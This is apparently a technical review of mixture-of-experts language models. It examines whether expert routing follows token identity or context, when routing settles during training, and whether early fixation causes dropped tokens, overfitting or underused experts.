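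Lasy and colleagues also found that each expert covers several subjects. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. In a deep layer of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. Random features would fall into about 16.6 groups, and features on a single subject would fall into one. They propose that an expert can handle several unrelated kinds of input because these rarely occur together and so interfere little with each other. If so, the router could send both meanings of "bank" to the same expert, and the expert could still process them quite differently.

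In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues looked for experts that specialise in types of reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated science task and found a feature that was active on tokens including "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". Several experts processed most of the tokens on which this feature was active. Routing different token IDs to the same experts would be a sign of context sensitivity, but some of these experts also often processed "reactor" and "microscope", which were common in the task. They may have processed many tokens throughout that text, whether or not the feature was active.

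### What the router can pick up from the hidden state

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains context sensitivity by the geometry of the hidden states. Because the router is a linear function, similar hidden states must produce similar scores. If $W$ is the router's matrix, and $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the hidden states of two token occurrences, then

$$\left\| W h_a - W h_b \right\| \le \left\| W \right\| \left\| h_a - h_b \right\|$$

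where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The paper derives a tighter limit from the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and tests the relationship on 16 web texts in a middle layer of five models. Token pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores. Pairs with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not.

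Context can change a fixed router's scores only by changing the hidden state, and whether the token goes to a different expert depends on the direction of that change as well as its size. Suppose the router's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token with hidden state (0.6, 0.5) then scores 0.6 for the first expert and 0.5 for the second, so it goes to the first. If context adds (0.3, 0.3) to the hidden state, both scores rise by 0.3 and the token still goes to the first expert. If context adds (0, 0.2) instead, the second expert's score rises to 0.7 and the token goes to the second expert.

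The limit applies to the experts' scores, not to which experts are selected. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse the selection, so the paper's claim that similar hidden states must activate similar experts holds only when the scores are not close to a tie.

This account is compatible with both kinds of specialisation. Routing will follow the token ID if the hidden states of all occurrences of "bank" stay close together, and the meaning if attention moves the two senses far enough apart in a direction that affects the ranking. The paper predicts that context gains influence with depth and supports this with an example from gpt-oss-20b. The experts chosen for "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Like the "bank" example, this is a single comparison without a same-sense baseline,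 so it shows that context gains influence but not that the meaning of "apple" is responsible.

Routing was not always more responsive to the subject in deeper layers. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model was processing them. The selections diverged as the model generated its answer to the question. The paper suggests that this model begins its answers in much the same way whatever the prompt, so its last hidden states become similar before generation starts. ERNIE-4.5, which lacks the same reasoning format, showed no comparable convergence. A router that selected almost the same experts for every text would have a low $H(E \mid X)$ even if it ignored token IDs, so $H(E \mid X)$ should be compared with $H(E)$, the uncertainty about the expert before the token is known.

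Context-dependent routing may also follow something other than the subject of the text. The same paper ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by two different language models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, which is no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to two different problems. Part of this must come from different word choices, since the comparison pools all the tokens in a solution. Even so, an analysis of experts by topic could miss much of what influences the router.

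### Do the results contradict one another?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the measures, which can give different but accurate descriptions of the same router. Suppose a router with two experts per token always selects expert 5 for "bank", and adds expert 9 if the text is about rivers and expert 14 if it is about money. A plot like those of Xue and colleagues would show three of 32 experts handling every occurrence, which looks like strong specialisation by token ID. A test like that of Olson and colleagues would show that two sentences share both experts if "bank" has the same meaning in each and only one if the meaning differs, which looks like strong dependence on context.

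Differences between the models help reconcile the weak effect of context that Arnold and colleagues found in decoders with the clear effect that Olson and colleagues found. The Switch models that Arnold and colleagues studied were trained to fill in masked stretches of text, while those that Olson and colleagues studied were trained to continue text and had already processed the whole sentence. The Switch decoders with 64 and 128 experts were also more responsive to context than average.

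Differences in layer depth reconcile some of the other findings, but probably not OpenMoE's. The "apple" example and the growing role of the predicted token in OLMoE both fit a pattern in which token identity matters most in the first layers. But the OpenMoE layer that Xue and colleagues plotted comes after at least 12 blocks, which gave attention ample opportunity to add context.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes OpenMoE's result to insufficient training. That is possible, but OpenMoE had trained on more than a trillion tokens, and Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, though not in Mixtral. If too little training were the cause, $H(E \mid X)$ should rise over successive OpenMoE checkpoints.

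The results from DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral conflict with the broad claim that routing follows the token ID regardless of context. The claim could still be nearly true of OpenMoE, since Xue and colleagues did not compare the experts it uses for different meanings of the same word. OpenMoE scored 49.8 per cent on their WiC benchmark, about the level of guessing, but two dense models did no better, so the score is little help in judging OpenMoE's hidden states. Recording the router's selections for the WiC sentence pairs at all five released checkpoints would show whether OpenMoE's routing responds to meaning, and whether it already did so when the experts for "ed" and "an" had settled.

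## Does specialisation fixed early mostly record early token statistics?

A finished router can respond to context and still owe much of its division of labour to the start of training, when the model had learned little more than which tokens are common and what usually follows them. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Early in training, hidden states mostly carry the identity of the current token.
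2. The first useful way to divide tokens among experts is therefore by token ID and frequency.
3. Feedback between the router and the experts preserves that division.
4. The finished model's specialisation inherits it.

There is good evidence about the order in which language models learn to predict. There is less evidence for each later step of the argument, and the claim about inheritance seems not to have been tested directly.

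### What do language models learn first?

Early in training, a language model's predictions hardly depend on the context. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) found that translation models first learned to predict words in proportion to their overall frequency, whatever the context, and that this took hundreds or even thousands of updates. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), models' predictions first matched these frequencies, then bigram probabilities, which depend only on the previous token, and later became more nuanced. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found a similar progression in over 1,400 checkpoints of Transformers and two other architectures, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As training went on, the predictions followed the statistics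 of longer and longer word sequences.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found the same order for individual token occurrences. For each one, it measured the shortest context that let a model recover 90 per cent of its full-context performance. The longer this context was, the later the model learned the occurrence, and the trend continued past 256 tokens.

The bigram stage matters most for routing. When a model predicts the token after "match", the hidden state starts as the embedding of "match", so the model can make a bigram prediction without attention. The token ID is also very informative. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* found an average divergence of 3.86 between bigram and unigram (single-word) probabilities, where 0 would mean that the previous token was no help. While a model predicts this way, its prediction is the same for both senses of "match",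 so routing them to different experts would not help.

The earlier, frequency-based stage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can reproduce word frequencies with a fixed set of output scores, whatever its hidden states contain.

The main objection is that all these studies measured predictions, while a router takes hidden states as input. Contextual information could be present in the hidden state before it has much effect on the output. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) gives some reason to think that context matters early. It compared a small GPT-2 model with a model that uses only word frequencies, testing both on grammatical phenomena. The frequency model was perfect on seven phenomena, nearly perfect on one and wrong every time on eight. The GPT-2 model at first behaved much like the frequency model, and scored 0 per cent on three of the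 eight phenomena that the frequency model failed, where guessing would have scored 50. The resemblance faded quickly, and the GPT-2 model was already starting to learn grammar at that stage. Networks trained without word order, or with a window of only five tokens, also resembled the GPT-2 model more closely than tables of word sequences did. Comparing an early model only with such tables can therefore make it look simpler than it is.

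The timing fits the argument in small models. Jha and colleagues saw many assignments form between steps 200 and 600, within the range of updates that *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* gives for learning word frequencies. OLMoE's first checkpoint, at step 5,000, probably comes too late to show whether routing formed during that stage. The argument's first premise is well supported for predictions but untested for the hidden states that routers read. Researchers could test it by measuring, every few hundred steps, how much of the variation in those states the token ID explains.

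### Is token ID the first useful way to divide tokens?

Common tokens dominate the early updates. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the text and "match" makes up one token in 100,000, a batch of two million tokens contains "the" 100,000 times and "match" 20 times, perhaps six of them in its rarer sense. The updates therefore carry far more information about how "the" differs from "match" than about how the two senses of "match" differ.

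However, some contextual distinctions are also very common, such as whether a token appeared in code, which made up about half of OpenMoE's early training data. Xue and colleagues found that most experts nevertheless processed similar shares of the tokens from code, books and other sources. This supports the second step of the argument, although the comparison does not show what the router did in the first few thousand steps.

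OLMoE is a counterexample. Muennighoff and colleagues found that one expert in the first layer was among the eight selected for nearly every token from scientific papers, while general web text used the experts much more evenly. Words such as "the" are common in both, so it would be hard to produce this pattern by routing on token IDs alone. But they measured this in the finished model, and the first layer was the slowest to settle, so the split could have developed late.

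There is little evidence on whether token frequency has a separate influence. Japanese and Korean use different scripts, so they share few token IDs, but OpenMoE preferentially routed both to expert 14. Both were rare in the training data, and a router that grouped rare tokens would produce this result. But Chinese was also rare, and OpenMoE preferentially routed it to experts 5 and 16.

StableMoE's frozen assignments are the most direct evidence of how a router divides tokens early in training, and they grouped tokens by word class and subject. But the distilled router takes only token IDs as input, so it would have produced groups of token IDs even if the original router had divided tokens by context.

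An early split that looks like a division by token ID could also be a division by predicted token. During the bigram stage, the model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the two kinds of routing look the same. Once the model learns to use context, a router that follows the predicted token becomes sensitive to context too, even though its rule hasn't changed. OLMoE's later layers follow the predicted token more closely than the current one. Early routing by token ID is plausible, but even clear evidence of it would not show which of the two rules the router had learned.

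### Does the first division last?

Feedback makes it hard to move tokens away from the experts that have learned to process them, and OpenMoE kept routing the tokens "ed" and "an" to the same experts through a large change in the training data. But if routing only preserved the earliest statistics, the association between token IDs and experts should be strong from the start, then stay the same or weaken as the model learned to use context.

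In FLAME-MoE, the link between experts and particular tokens appears to strengthen during training. Kang and colleagues took the token IDs most closely tied to each last-layer expert and looked at how they were routed at earlier checkpoints. The share of those tokens' occurrences that went to the expert mostly rose over training.

Choosing the tokens by their final shares exaggerates the rise. Even if every share drifted at random and the average stayed flat, the tokens with the highest final shares would mostly be those whose shares happened to rise. Choosing tokens by their shares at the first checkpoint would create the opposite bias. Averaging over all token IDs, or calculating how uncertain the choice of expert remains at each checkpoint once the token ID is known, would avoid both biases.

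If the rise is real, the association between token IDs and experts comes partly from later training. But the whole FLAME-MoE run ends at about the token count of OLMoE's first checkpoint, so its curves could cover only the early period in which a much longer run settles how to divide tokens among experts.

In *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE over a larger part of training. They looked for grokking, in which a model's performance on new examples improves long after its loss on the training examples has levelled off. They took samples of mathematics, code, books and chemistry from the training data, and kept those on which the loss had become low and stayed low. For each sample, they wrote the experts selected in every layer as one sequence, called a pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions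 needed to turn one into the other.

Most samples started with nearly identical pathways, which diverged and grew more alike again only after the loss had levelled off. In one group this happened at step 125,000, about a tenth of the way through training, and the distances between pathways kept falling afterwards. The fall was steepest in the shallow layers, while in the last layer the pathways grew further apart. The abstract gives a simpler account, describing pathways as random and specific to each sample at first, and more structured and shared later.

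The nearly identical start does not necessarily contradict an early split by token ID. Each pathway describes a whole sample, and the definition does not specify how the experts for the sample's tokens are combined. Two passages with a similar mix of common words could therefore have nearly the same pathway even if every token ID had its own experts.

The later convergence could partly come from how distance is measured. Li and colleagues list each layer's experts until their combined gate values pass a threshold, so the list gets shorter as the router becomes more confident. Two samples with no experts in common are eight substitutions apart if each list has eight experts but only three apart if each has three, so the distance would fall even though the samples still shared no experts. Dividing by the length of the pathway would correct for this, and Li and colleagues did use a normalised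 distance when they compared pathways with test accuracy. Those correlations were between −0.93 and −0.98, but they appear to rest on about five checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate strongly.

Even with these problems, the results make it less likely that routing simply records early token statistics, because routing appears to have been reorganised long after the model learned the samples. They do not show whether the new pathways depended less on token IDs, because samples with similar content also share vocabulary and the study did not compare the same token ID in different samples. The third step therefore holds in a limited form. Many early selections survive, but too much routing changes later to assume that any particular kind of token keeps them.

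### Does the finished model inherit the early division?

A finished router may sort tokens by ID because token IDs are useful throughout training. In OLMoE, "Sunday" and "Tuesday" share an expert, and they occur in similar contexts at every stage, so a router could still put them together even if it retained nothing from early training. The final assignment is inherited from early statistics only if different early statistics would have changed it.

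An experiment could test this by swapping "Sunday" and "copper" in the text for the first 1 per cent of training and then restoring them. If early statistics have a lasting effect, "Sunday" should still share experts with metals at the end of training more often than in an ordinary run. If the assignments return to normal, the router has adapted to the later statistics. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

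Without such a test, the best evidence is how far finished models depart from a division by token ID. When Zhou and colleagues compared neurons using only the token IDs that every subject shares, 6 to 11 IDs remained, making up 9 to 16 per cent of the text. Such common tokens should have shaped early routing the most, yet the neurons used for them still differed between subjects. Token identity also helped explain which neurons the subjects had in common. The result concerns the experts' contents as well as the routing, so an inherited division of tokens could still exist alongside it.

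The influence of token identity also varies with depth. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compared the routing of several continuations of the same code prompt. Token identity was the main influence on routing in the input layers, but the results from the middle layers contradicted the claim that routing is independent of context. The paper also cites a multilingual study in which languages used different experts in the shallow and deep layers but shared experts in the middle ones. Since most languages have their own token IDs, routing in the middle layers must group tokens by something other than ID. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, the same six-token sentence used different experts in an everyday text than in a medical one.

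These results rule out the strong version of the conclusion, in which final specialisation is only a division by token ID. A weaker version could still be true, in which the router first assigns "match" to a small group of experts because of the token's early statistics, and later uses context to choose among them.

### Why "Output Dilution" says little about routing

An expert's specialisation can mean which tokens it receives or what it does with them. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied the second kind at 11 OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.2 million, and found no expert that specialised in moral content at any of them.

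The test used 240 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that had moral content and one that did not. In one pair, an employee reports her company's illegal dumping in the first sentence and its quarterly earnings in the second. For each of the 1,024 experts, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the expert's output which kind of sentence it had processed. Probes in the most accurate layer averaged 92.1 per cent accuracy at step 5,000 and 93.7 per cent at step 1.2 million. Accuracy was almost equally high for every expert, and the five best experts were mostly different at each checkpoint.

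Reblitz-Richardson obtained these outputs by bypassing the router and giving every expert the same input, the average of the hidden states of all tokens in the sentence. That average already contains the moral information, if only because it reflects which words are in the sentence. An expert can pass some of this information on without any training on moral content. Experts with random parameters might do almost as well, and would be a useful comparison. The result shows that many experts can process this kind of content when they receive it, but not which experts receive it in normal use. Because the words alone could supply the moral information, high accuracy at step 5,000 is not evidence that hidden states carried much context by then.

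In a separate measurement that did involve the router, the largest difference in an expert's average routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8 percentage points, which Reblitz-Richardson considers negligible. But with 64 experts the average probability is 1.6 per cent, so a difference of that size would more than double it for a typical expert. The router also received averaged hidden states, which it never does in normal use. Because the paired sentences share much of their wording, a router that sorted tokens purely by ID would show small differences too. None of this shows whether the routing was inherited from early token statistics or developed later.

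### Is Mixtral a natural experiment?

If routing follows token IDs because hidden states contain little context when the routing forms, a router that starts with contextual hidden states should behave differently. Mixtral's router may have started this way. Xue and colleagues found specialisation by token ID in OpenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They attribute the difference to upcycling, in which developers copy the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model to make the experts and add a new router. If Mixtral was upcycled from the dense model Mistral-7B, its router could have used contextual hidden states from its first training step.

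In upcycling, the experts also begin as identical copies. The prediction error adjusts a selected expert's score according to how its output differs from the layer's combined output. If the gate values sum to 1, identical experts produce no such difference, so the error does not initially push the router towards any expert. The copies start to differ only because the new router happens to send them different tokens, and all of them already have the dense model's abilities. The feedback loop therefore has much smaller differences to amplify than in a model with randomly initialised experts.

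If contextual hidden states are responsible, Mixtral should specialise less by token ID and more by context, whereas if identical experts are responsible, it should specialise less by any criterion. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts almost evenly in every subject area, while OLMoE used some experts much more than others, depending on the subject. They suspect that Mixtral's experts hold similar knowledge because they started out identical. The finding favours identical experts as the explanation but does not rule out contextual hidden states, since Mixtral's expert selections do respond somewhat to word meaning.

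The comparison has other flaws. Mixtral activates two of its eight experts for each token, so even a random router would send a quarter of a token's occurrences to any given expert, twice the share in OLMoE. The models were also trained on different data, and the evidence that Mixtral was upcycled is an online post that Xue and colleagues cite. OLMoE, which was trained from scratch, shows that a router can come to depend on context without upcycling.

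Xue and colleagues nevertheless propose a way to avoid specialisation by token ID. Developers would train a dense model on about 20 per cent of the tokens, convert it into a mixture-of-experts model, and train that on the remaining 80 per cent. The router would form its first assignments after the model had learned to use context.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested upcycling from a much later starting point. They converted a dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens into one with eight experts, two of them active, and trained it on another 610 billion. An equivalent model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to outperform it at around 600 billion. In another test, they replaced half of each copied expert's parameters with random numbers to make the experts less alike. After 700 billion tokens, the version without this noise was still slightly better,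 though the two seemed to be converging. Starting with identical experts may therefore do little harm to prediction accuracy, but this comparison did not measure specialisation. The long dense training may also have left the model less able to change than one converted after 20 per cent.

A controlled version of the Mixtral comparison could separate the two explanations. Researchers would copy the embeddings and attention layers from a partly trained dense model into two new models. In the first, the experts in each layer would start as identical copies of the dense feed-forward layer. In the second, they would differ from the start. If early access to context prevents specialisation by token ID, that specialisation should be weak in both models. If starting with identical experts prevents it, it should return in the second model.

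## Does early fixation harm the model?

Researchers have linked early fixation to three problems: tokens that lose their experts late in a text, overfitting to repeated training data, and underuse of the most valuable experts. There is good evidence that each problem exists in at least some models, but much less that early fixation causes them, because a router that settled late could also produce them.

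### Why later tokens lose their experts

OpenMoE limits each expert's capacity and drops tokens that the router sends to a full expert. Experts fill up in reading order, so the dropped tokens come towards the end of a text. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) counts a token as dropped only when none of its chosen experts has room, but a token sent to two experts can also lose just one.

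*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives a formula for the share of dropped tokens. If the router sends $n_i$ tokens to expert $i$, the average per expert is $\bar n$, and the capacity factor is $c$, the share is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\; n_i - c\,\bar n)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

In the earlier example of 800 tokens and four experts with room for 250 each, the layer drops nothing if the experts receive 220, 210, 190 and 180 tokens. If they receive 400, 200, 120 and 80, it drops 150 tokens, or 19 per cent. If the busiest expert's tokens are spread evenly through the text, that expert is full after token 500, and the layer drops half of the remaining 300 tokens.

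Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE dropped few tokens on RedPajama and The Stack, which supplied its pretraining data, even after position 1,500. On multilingual text and instruction data, it dropped a large share of the later tokens. They attribute this to the router learning to balance the load on pretraining data, settling early, and keeping the same assignments when the text changed.

Models without a capacity limit, such as OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, do not drop tokens in this way. Each expert processes every token it receives, so an uneven load slows the layer down instead. In the example, if each expert runs on its own processor, the layer has to wait for the expert with 400 tokens and takes twice as long as it would with an even load. Software can offset much of the imbalance when several experts share a processor, but not when a very large model has only one expert on each.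 When Xue and colleagues imposed a capacity limit on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, these models also dropped tokens late in the text.

### Is early fixation to blame for the dropped tokens?

Xue and colleagues suspect that dropped tokens hurt OpenMoE's chat version on MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up. The other three models in the table are dense.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Fall |
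|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2.51 | 2.35 | 0.16 |
| TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 4.08 | 2.54 | 1.54 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 4.36 | 3.62 | 0.74 |
| OpenMoE-8B | 4.69 | 3.26 | 1.43 |

The second-turn scores are weak evidence that dropping tokens did much damage. OpenMoE's score fell nearly twice as far as OpenLLaMA's, but TinyLLaMA's fell even further, and TinyLLaMA has no experts that could fill up.

A dropped token also loses less in OpenMoE than in many other designs, because only four of the 24 blocks contain experts, and each of those four also has an ordinary feed-forward network that processes every token. *Capacity-Aware Inference* recommends dropping some tokens on purpose. In Mixtral's instruction-tuned version, dropping 12 per cent of overloaded tokens made the model 85 per cent faster, and the method kept performance competitive. Running OpenMoE on MT-Bench without its capacity limit would show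 how much of the second-turn fall comes from dropping.

The uneven load could arise without early fixation, because the load-balancing loss evens out the load only on the text in the training batches. A router that kept changing until the last step of pretraining would still have learned to balance pretraining text, and its load could be just as uneven on instructions. Mixtral also dropped tokens late in the sequence under a capacity limit, although Xue and colleagues did not find that its experts specialise by token ID, as OpenMoE's do.

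Xue and colleagues fine-tuned OpenMoE on 58,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, and found no significant difference in how many tokens it dropped. Early fixation could explain this, but so could the small amount of training. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, the fine-tuning would amount to 58 million tokens, or about 0.005 per cent of pretraining. Even a router that had settled only at the end of pretraining might not have changed much over so few tokens.

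They propose mixing instruction data into the warm-up phase of pretraining, so that the router learns to balance it before the assignments settle. This would also test whether timing matters. If routing settles during the warm-up, adding instruction data then should reduce dropping more than adding the same amount halfway through training.

### Do fixed assignments make experts overfit?

The second problem does not involve dropped tokens, because Jha and colleagues' models have no capacity limit. They kept the total amount of training text constant and varied how much of it was unique. Their smallest models trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which could all be different or could be 50 million tokens repeated 32 times.

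Dense models got slightly worse on new text starting at about eight repetitions, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters clearly got worse starting at about four. The mixture-of-experts models were still ahead at 16 repetitions but fell behind at 32. The table shows losses for a dense model and one with 64 experts, averaged over five runs with different random starting points.

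| Model and text | Loss without repetition | Loss with 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, training text | 4.57 | 4.27 |
| Dense, new text | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| 64 experts, training text | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| 64 experts, new text | 4.46 | 6.32 |

On new text, the mixture-of-experts model went from 0.35 better than the dense model to 0.84 worse. Meanwhile, its loss on the training text fell sharply, which is typical of memorisation. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.05 for these averages, so random variation cannot explain the reversal.

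Jha and colleagues suggest that early fixation makes the overfitting worse, because each expert keeps training on the same small share of the text. This effect could be large. With four of 64 experts active, each expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens on average. If the assignments never change, an expert trains on about 3 million of the 50 million unique tokens and processes each one 32 times. If the router instead drew new random assignments on every pass, the expert would process about 44 million unique tokens, each a little over twice on average. The attention layers would process every token 32 times in both cases.

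The experts also became harder to replace as repetition increased. Jha and colleagues measured this with the knockout cost, the rise in loss when they set one expert's output to zero in the finished model. Between no repetition and 32 repetitions, the median knockout cost grew by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts and 2.3 in models with 128. This fits their explanation, but a model that has memorised more text could depend more on each expert for other reasons.

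Several of their other results count against the explanation. First, overfitting tracked the total number of parameters. A dense model with about 194 million parameters had a response to repetition between those of two mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters. The dense model has no router, so capacity to memorise may account for most of the difference between the two designs.

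Dropout provides a more direct test. It greatly reduced overfitting at high repetition rates, and with enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models did better than dense ones even at 64 repetitions. It also reduced the harm from knockouts at every repetition rate. If dropout worked by stopping experts from repeatedly receiving the same tokens, routing should have become less stable.

The wording makes it unclear how dropout affected routing. In the main text, Jha and colleagues write that models with dropout showed "less routing ossification" at 64 repetitions, "even though they overfit far less". In the next sentence, they treat dropout as having no effect on ossification, but they write in the figure caption that routing stability increased with the dropout rate. "Even though" makes sense only if routing was at least as fixed with dropout as without it, so "less" is probably a slip for "more".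 In that case, overfitting fell while routing became more stable, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. If "less" is correct, the result would support the explanation.

Jha and colleagues conclude from this experiment that overfitting depends mainly on what each expert learns and only secondarily on routing. This conclusion is in tension with their introduction, which presents early stabilisation as making overfitting worse. Dropout also helped dense models, which have no router, so at least part of its benefit cannot depend on routing.

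They also tried router jitter, which multiplies each number in the router's input by a random factor during training. Changes of up to 40 per cent had no clear effect on performance. This may be only weak evidence against the explanation, because many tokens could have kept the same experts despite the jitter. Jitter changes several hundred numbers independently, so part of the noise cancels out when the router adds them up into a score.

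A more informative experiment would compare, at each repetition rate, a learned router with a fixed table that assigns experts by token ID. If fixed assignments cause the overfitting, the model with the table should overfit sooner.

Repeating only part of the data may also do less harm. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with unrepeated web text, the loss on academic text rose less when the papers made up a smaller share of the mix. Mixing web text with repeated code did not reduce the harm in this way.

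### Are the most useful experts underused?

In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the load-balancing loss first limits how often the router can select any one expert, and that routing then settles while the experts are still learning. As a result, they argue, an expert that becomes very good at mathematics late in training still receives only the share of tokens it had before.

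To test whether finished models underuse some experts, they changed the routing without any further training. For each subject, they listed the experts that the router selected unusually often, then removed each in turn and kept the few whose removal changed the model's predictions most. Across all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, this left three experts for mathematics, three for general reasoning and two for code. When one of these experts ranked from ninth to sixteenth for a token, they used it in place of the eighth-ranked expert.

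| Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the change | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.67% | 85.33% | 7 of 150 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.20% | 96.60% | 7 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 65.66% | 69.19% | 7 of 198 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 71.34% | 75.61% | 7 of 164 |

The AIME figures combine five runs on 30 problems, and the others come from single runs. Seven extra correct answers on any one of these tests could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues also chose their replacement rule partly by its results on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. But accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of four models and six tests, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck.

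An earlier experiment provides better evidence of a real gain. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Chen and colleagues found three experts that improved results on Winogrande, a test of common sense, when the model used them for every token. The same three experts also raised accuracy on HellaSwag, another common-sense test, which played no part in choosing them. Accuracy rose from 62.44 to 64.47 per cent, or roughly 200 more correct answers out of about 10,000.

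The gains show that better selections exist, but not why the router failed to make them. The load-balancing loss could limit an expert's use even if routing never became fixed. The router also gets no information about the outputs of experts it does not select, so it could fail to select a good one at any stage of training.

Another possibility is that the original routing is a reasonable compromise for text in general, and the change helps because Chen and colleagues know the subject of each test. They partly ruled this out by promoting the experts for all three subjects at once. AIME accuracy still rose by 3.33 points, GPQA-Diamond by 2.02 and HumanEval+ by 3.05. These gains are smaller than those from promoting only the matching subject's experts, but they show that most of the benefit does not depend on knowing the subject in advance.

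For evidence about timing, they cite OLMoE's saturation figures, one of which they mistakenly credit to OpenMoE. These figures do not show when routing settled in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they modified. Even in OLMoE, enough expert selections changed late in training that an expert's share of tokens could still have shifted. Some experts had also come to dominate their subject. One processed 66.9 per cent of the tokens in code tasks, more than ten times its share if tokens were spread evenly across experts.

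Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the cause, because that would require repeating pretraining with different routing and balancing. A test using OLMoE's released checkpoints could take less compute. If experts change so that assignments that settled early no longer suit them, promoting the best experts should help little at early checkpoints and more at later ones.

*VER* (2025) describes a clearer case of a router that commits too soon, though in a robot control system. The small router adapted faster than the large network that used its output, and settled on a nearly arbitrary subset of experts that varied with the random starting point. Starting with all experts active and gradually reducing their number made the router explore more and converge more consistently across runs. In language models, however, the load-balancing loss already prevents the router from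 abandoning most experts, so the same remedy might help less.

### What settled routing makes easier

Early fixation may harm the model, but routing that keeps changing can harm it too. Xu and colleagues think experts need stable routing to specialise. Two results fit this view. Freezing StableMoE's assignments gave a small gain, and Fan and colleagues' model did worse when they drew a new random router at every step. A router that settles early gives each expert more time to learn from a consistent set of tokens, which should help if the set is reasonable.

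Stable routing can also simplify fine-tuning. OLMoE's developers switched off the load-balancing loss when they trained the model to follow instructions, which could have left some experts unused. To check, they calculated the loss before and after this training. A higher loss means a less even load.

| Text | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 12.22 | 12.16 |
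| GitHub | 13.85 | 14.85 |
| Wikipedia | 14.48 | 14.24 |
| General web text | 9.09 | 9.13 |

The balance on instruction data barely changed. Leaving out the loss also improved the average benchmark score, from 52.8 to 54.0 after instruction tuning and from 57.1 to 57.7 after further training on human preferences.

The developers think the balance held because routing is largely determined early in pretraining. The balance would also have held if routing had settled late, but before fine-tuning began. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron rankings and found that fine-tuning also changes the rest of the model very little.

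OLMoE's load was less even on instruction data than on general web text, much as in OpenMoE. It was less even still on GitHub and Wikipedia, which resemble parts of OLMoE's pretraining data. An uneven load, like the one behind OpenMoE's dropped tokens, can therefore occur on familiar text too, because a router can balance a mixture of sources without balancing each one. The load on GitHub became less even during instruction tuning. This caused no dropped tokens in OLMoE, but a model with a capacity limit might drop more code after similar training.
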